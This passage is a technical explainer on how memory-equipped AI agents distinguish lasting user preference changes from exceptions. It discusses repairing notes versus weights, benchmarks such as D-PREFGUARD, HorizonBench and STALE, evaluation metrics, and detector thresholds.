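With a complete record, an agent can restore an earlier note without affecting anything else it has learned. Copies of the mistake may still survive elsewhere, as most saved claims did in the tests by Mao and colleagues, but an auditor can at least search the text for them.

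Weights are harder to repair without side effects. A developer can restore a copy of the model from before the mistake, but this also removes everything the model has learned since. If someone notices the mistake after a month, the user loses a month of useful corrections, as does everyone else who shares the model.

The developer could instead train the model back towards the old preference, and the experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues suggests that this can work quickly. But this training doesn't restore the earlier weights, so side effects of the first change could remain.

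Training can also erase older abilities or preferences, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* distinguishes this from the distortion of written notes. A standard remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, which again is possible only if someone kept them.

Giving each user a separate adapter, a small set of weights added to an unchanged main model, would limit the damage from a mistaken correction. Developers could delete that user's adapter and train a new one from the user's log with the correction removed. This would take more work than restoring a note, and the new adapter would still need testing.

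An agent should therefore keep a new preference in a note while it might still be an exception. If a developer later trains the preference into the weights, they should keep the original log so they can retrain the model if the preference turns out to be wrong.

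## Testing whether an agent tells changes from exceptions

A developer can't judge from ordinary use how well an agent interprets corrections, because nobody records what each user meant. In a test, the developer writes the histories and so knows the right answers in advance.

A good model for such a test is D-PREFGUARD, the benchmark that Hossain and colleagues built for their CAPTURE system. It contains 2,400 histories of 12 to 20 turns, which language models wrote for 480 simulated users. Each user has one history in each of five groups, or tracks. Two tracks cover planted text and conflicts between a user's wishes and safety rules. The other three cover the kinds of history in this table, which adapts them to the long-answer example.

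| History | Long-answer example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The user objects to 5% of long answers throughout | Keep the note |
| Abrupt change | The rate jumps to 60% at one point | Replace the note |
| Gradual change | The rate climbs to 60% over several interactions | Replace the note, perhaps a little later |
| Recurring change | The user switches two or three times between long and short answers | Bring back the earlier preference each time |
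| Context-bound change | The user wants short standup notes and long design reviews | Keep the note and add a narrower one |
| Sarcasm, typos and weak evidence | The user jokes, "Just answer in one word from now on" | Leave the note alone |

In histories that include a change, the change comes between turns 5 and 12, and a gradual change takes three to five pieces of evidence to complete. Events are five minutes to two weeks apart. The agent sees the text, time and channel of each message, but not the track or the change point. One language model wrote all the test histories and none of the training ones, so an agent can't score well just by learning one writer's habits.

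Even people found some of the histories ambiguous. Three annotators labelled 300 of them, and their agreement was 0.73 out of 1 on the track and 0.70 on the position of the change, so a tester shouldn't expect a perfect score from an agent. A useful addition would be a busy week, in which the user objects to several long answers and then accepts them again, because long exceptions are especially hard for detectors.

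Histories of 20 turns are too short to measure rare false alarms. The test portion of D-PREFGUARD has 96 histories without a change, or at most 1,920 turns. The CUSUM detector in the running example, with an average run length of 1,470, would raise about one false alarm across those turns. To estimate that average to within about 10%, a tester needs roughly 100 false alarms, or about 147,000 long answers. Running that many takes a lot of computation with a full agent but only seconds with simulated objections and acceptances. A developer can therefore test the detector alone on long artificial logs, then test the whole agent on a smaller number of written conversations.

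### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| False updates | Changes to active notes per 1,000 interactions when no lasting change has happened |
| Missed updates | Share of lasting changes that the agent's answers still don't reflect after, say, 20 interactions |
| Delay | Interactions between a lasting change and the first answer that follows it |
| Wrong scope | Share of corrections after which the agent gets at least one context wrong |
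| Questions asked | Questions per 100 interactions, and the share of them that were needed |
| Recovery | Corrections a user has to make before a wrong note stops affecting answers |

Delay is misleading on its own. If the tester leaves out missed changes, an agent that notices half of all changes within two interactions and never notices the others has an average delay of at most two.

To test scope, the tester has to check every correction in at least two contexts. *PairPref* (2026) keeps the preference and the request the same and varies only the situation, so any difference in the right answer comes from whether the preference applies. Testing in one context would have hidden the scope errors that agents with file memory made in Li, Chen and colleagues' MemPABench tests. CAPTURE's classifier sometimes confuses narrowing a preference with replacing it. When it should have narrowed a preference,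 it did so 72% of the time and replaced the whole preference 9% of the time. When it should have replaced a preference, it narrowed the preference instead 10% of the time.

A tester can measure recovery by planting a wrong note, having the simulated user correct it once, and checking the next few answers. The test should include other tasks that the wrong note could affect.

An answer can also mix current and outdated preferences. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, propose a score for this:

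score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

P is the share of valid facts that the answer includes, F is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the outdated facts' share of all the facts checked. With three valid facts and one outdated one, an answer that includes all four facts scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, though it would score 1 if only valid facts counted. An empty answer scores 0. The penalty is small when there is only one outdated fact, even if that fact ruins the answer, so a tester should also report how often outdated facts appear.

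A control agent that always receives the correct preference helps show how much of an agent's error comes from what it remembers. In D-PREFGUARD, Hossain and colleagues measure regret, which is how much worse an agent's chosen answer is than the best one available, on a scale from 0 to 1. CAPTURE's regret was 0.27 and the control's was 0.08, so most of CAPTURE's regret came from what it remembered, and the rest from how it used a correct memory.

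### Why a test needs histories without changes

If every history in a test contains a lasting change, an agent scores best by treating every correction as lasting. The running example shows how much this can distort the results.

| Agent | Mean delay after a change | Chance of a false update in 100 long answers with no change |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its note at the first objection | 1.7 long answers | 99.4% |
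| Uses CUSUM with a threshold of ln 200 | 5.4 long answers | 6% to 7% |
| Never changes its note | Never notices | 0% |

The first agent would score highest on a test with only changes, even though it would wrongly rewrite the note of almost every satisfied user. If the test had no changes, the third agent would score highest.

On D-PREFGUARD, the memory that favours recent statements accepted far more jokes and typos than CAPTURE did. But on HorizonBench, which tests whether models keep up with changing preferences, Hossain and colleagues found that it scored slightly higher than CAPTURE on revising beliefs, 0.79 to 0.78. HorizonBench includes preferences that stay the same, but it has no separate histories for slips or one-off exceptions.

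Some newer tests cover both kinds of mistake. *MemSyco-Bench* mixes tasks in which an agent should use a remembered preference with tasks in which it should ignore one, so an agent can't do well on all of them by always using remembered preferences or always ignoring them.

The mix of genuine updates and non-updates in a test also affects its results. CAPTURE followed 83.5% of genuine updates and admitted 8.9% of harmless non-updates. If the two were equally common, about 90% of the updates it accepted would be genuine, but if only one in 20 were a genuine update, that share would be about 33%. These shares are rough estimates, because the 83.5% rate counts answers and the 8.9% rate counts memory entries. Developers should therefore report results for each kind of history separately, then weight them by how often each kind occurs among their own users.

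The kind of change also makes a difference. This table shows regret after each kind of change in D-PREFGUARD, where lower is better.

| System | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring | Context-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed summary of the user | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Recency-based memory | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Memory that replaces contradicted claims | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| CAPTURE | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

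Recency-based memory did as well as CAPTURE on abrupt changes, where the newest statement is right, but worse on recurring and context-bound changes, where the agent still needs the old preference. Recurring changes were the hardest for every system in the table. CAPTURE mostly missed genuine updates when the user only hinted at them.

### HorizonBench and its difficult questions

The November 2026 version of HorizonBench contains 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users. Each user has about six months of conversations, and the model must choose which of five replies fits what the user wants now. If the user's preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

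Li, Paranjape and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. When models answered wrongly about a changed preference, they chose the reply that fit the old preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. All 25 models chose it more often than expected, 23 of them by a statistically significant margin.

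The low scores are partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They first gave each candidate question to five models without the user's full history and kept it only if all five answered wrongly. This removed questions that a model could answer from the current conversation alone. Of about 45,000 candidates, 9.4% passed, compared with the 33% expected if all five models had guessed at random. In the remaining questions, the right reply tends to look less attractive than the others to anyone who doesn't know the user. A model that makes too little use of the history can therefore score worse than random guessing.

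When the researchers required only three of the five models to be wrong, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points to 38.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. Neither of Claude's scores is an estimate of how often it would satisfy a real user. Comparisons between changed and unchanged preferences are more informative because both kinds went through the same filter.

That comparison shows a smaller problem than the headline score suggests. The models correctly identified 25.1% of changed preferences and 27.9% of unchanged ones. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences, but most of their errors would have occurred without any change. How often they chose the old preference also depended on which language model had written the histories. The old preference made up 38.2% of their errors on histories by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% and 24.6% on histories by two other models, which is close to an even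 spread across the wrong answers. So the benchmark gives good evidence that models struggle to work out current preferences from long histories, and weaker evidence that they particularly favor old ones.

### What happens when the user states the change

Li, Paranjape and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences, varying what the models could read.

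| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, although it cut the typical input from 117,000 tokens to about 5,300. The models had trouble inferring the new preference from a life event, such as a new job. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised their scores by 22 and 11 points.

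For GPT-6 Astra, the content of that sentence clearly made the difference, because an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox had almost no effect. For Gemini 4 Argon, the irrelevant sentence added 4.6 points, so part of its 11-point gain may have come from something other than the content.

These results support asking the user after a major life event, since the reply would supply the missing sentence. But even with that sentence, GPT-6 Astra was wrong about half the time, so a developer can't assume that an agent will follow a change the user has stated. The models did worse with their own notes, even when they were instructed to record any changed preference.

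Some questions may not have had a clear answer. In the earlier check of 60 changes, all three annotators picked the intended new preference for only 42. Given the full history, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% on the questions about those 42 changes, and GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3%. Ambiguity may explain part of Gemini's errors but explains little of GPT-6 Astra's.

### Recognising a change and acting on it

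*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice that a memory is out of date when the user never says so. In one example, a user who has said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In another, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg, and the agent has to work out that the injury affects the commute.

Each of the 400 scenarios has three questions. With the cyclist, the first question is whether the user still cycles to work. The second is a request for a bike maintenance plan, worded as if they do. The third is just a request for a commuting plan for the week. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing models, with 55.2% overall. The researchers also built a prototype called CUPMem, which checks old memories whenever new information arrives. It scored 68.0% using GPT-4o mini, which scored 8.7% on its own.

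| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct changes | Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on changes | CUPMem, direct changes | CUPMem, knock-on changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise that the memory is outdated | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Reject a request that assumes the old situation | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Act on the new situation without a hint | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini usually identified a memory as outdated when asked directly, but it went along with most requests that assumed the old situation. A tester who only questions the agent about its memory would miss this. CUPMem was much better at rejecting such requests but worse than Gemini at using the new situation in its plans.

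The researchers also examined how LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested, handled new information. It found the matching old memory in 60.5% of cases but classified only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update. LightMem then kept old memories alongside the new ones, and the old one usually ranked first in searches for the first two kinds of question.

Every scenario in *STALE* contains a real change, so the benchmark can't measure how often a system discards memories that are still true. CUPMem might do well partly because it retires old memories readily. An agent also needs to know how long a change will last. A broken leg usually heals, so in the cycling example the agent should stop suggesting the bike for a few months but remember that the user likes cycling. An agent that deleted that memory could pass all three questions and still give bad advice after the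 leg heals.

### Interests that expire

An agent also has to stop following a temporary preference when it ends. *Always-On Agents*, a survey from June 2026, criticizes preference benchmarks for treating stronger adherence as better and never giving an agent credit for correctly dropping a preference. *PersonaMem-v3*, which appeared in August, includes a test that gives this credit.

It classifies 1,554 preference trajectories by how a user's interest in a topic develops over 30 days:

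| Type | Share | What an agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced | 77% | Treat it as stable |
| Diminishing | 13% | Give it less weight over time |
| Emerging | 8% | Notice it early and watch for more evidence |
| Bursty | 1% | Treat it as temporary unless it returns |

These shares come from social-media activity, and bursts may be more common in requests to an assistant. The users in the data are also artificial. To protect privacy, the dataset's creators built each one from the pooled activity of about ten people with similar interests. An interest that seems to fade could therefore reflect a mixture of several people's habits.

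In the test of changing preferences, a short-term interest such as planning a cruise has ended, and the agent must answer without using it. GPT-5.5 with a written memory did best, scoring 79.9%, but it relied on the outdated interest in 25.7% of cases. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some answers must have earned credit despite using the outdated interest. GPT-5.5 with the Mem0 memory system scored 56.9% and used the outdated interest in 51.4% of cases.

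An agent that never noticed the cruise would also not mention it later. A second task therefore has the system rank social-media posts both while the interest is active and after it ends. The best system scored 60.3 out of 100 on a measure that is higher when the right posts are nearer the top. A test of answer length could use the same design, checking that the agent writes short answers during a busy week and long ones afterwards.

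### What simulated users can't show

A simulated user's preference changes when the test's designer decides, and the designer knows the new preference exactly. Real people are often unsure what they want. They leave unwanted answers uncorrected, hint at changes over several weeks and sometimes change their minds because of the agent. A simulation can include these behaviors, but its designer has to guess how often they occur or use rates measured elsewhere. Hossain and colleagues warn that their synthetic results, though useful for comparing systems, don't estimate how a system would perform in real use.

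Hossain and colleagues avoided some of these problems by replaying real conversations with their 40 participants. In the replay, CAPTURE's answers beat those of a model without personalisation more often than the answers from the memory that replaces contradicted claims did, by 4.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 8.0). The difference on the synthetic histories was 5.4 points. Participants also rated CAPTURE's answers slightly higher (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8). The advantage therefore seems to carry over to real conversations, though 40 people are too few to show which kinds of user benefit.

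A replay can't show how people would have reacted to a different agent. If the tested system would have written a short answer, the saved conversation still contains only the user's reaction to the original answer. When CAPTURE asked a question, the participant's stored label supplied the answer, so the reply was always correct, whereas real users sometimes misunderstand or ignore questions.

The participants also labelled each preference at the end of the session, so for a new one they had to predict whether it would last. Li, Paranjape and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their current ones. A better study would ask the same people to label the preferences again a month or two later.

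Developers can get some of these later labels from their own logs, if users agree. They can replay the first six weeks of a user's history and compare the agent's decisions with what the user did in the next six weeks. If the user soon went back to accepting long answers, the first objections were probably an exception. This works best for users whose agent kept writing long answers during the second six weeks.

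### Signs of a badly set threshold in the logs

Once an agent is in use, nobody knows the right answer for each correction, but mistakes still leave patterns in the logs.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Notes change after one or two ambiguous objections | Threshold too low |
| Many changed notes soon return to their old value | Threshold too low |
| Requests for more detail become common after the agent switches to short answers | Threshold too low |
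| Users repeat the same correction in several sessions | Threshold too high |
| Users edit a note by hand after making the same correction in conversation | Threshold too high |
| Users keep asking for less detail at work and more at home | Scope too broad |

If the agent has already updated its note and the user still has to repeat the correction, a lower threshold won't help.

Some reversals are normal, because about 31% of the changes the CUSUM detector reports would be false alarms even at the HorizonBench hazard rate. If users reverse well over half of the agent's changes, the threshold is probably too low, or the agent is treating exceptions as lasting changes.

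A developer can also estimate the share of wrong changes from users' requests for more detail. In the earlier example, short answers prompt such a request 10% of the time if the user prefers long ones and 2% of the time if the user prefers short ones. Suppose the developer collects the first five short answers after each of 400 changed notes and finds 120 requests for more detail. That is 6% of 2,000 answers, halfway between the two rates, so about half of the changes were probably wrong. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the two rates, which the developer could measure among users who have confirmed their preference.

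The developer can look for missed changes by checking the last ten long answers given to each user whose note still favours long answers. A contented user objects to three or more of the ten only about 1.2% of the time, while a user whose preference has changed does so about 99% of the time. If 5% of users in the sample object three or more times, roughly 4% of the sample probably have an outdated note. Some of the users who object this often will be having a busy week or objecting in only one context, so the developer should check when and where the objections came before lowering the threshold.

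These checks depend on users reacting to mistakes. If most people silently put up with the wrong answer length, the logs will show few problems at almost any threshold. In that case, the developer can run a second detector with a lower threshold that records its decisions without changing any notes. Asking a small sample of users about the cases where the two detectors disagree would show whether the lower threshold finds real changes or mostly false alarms.
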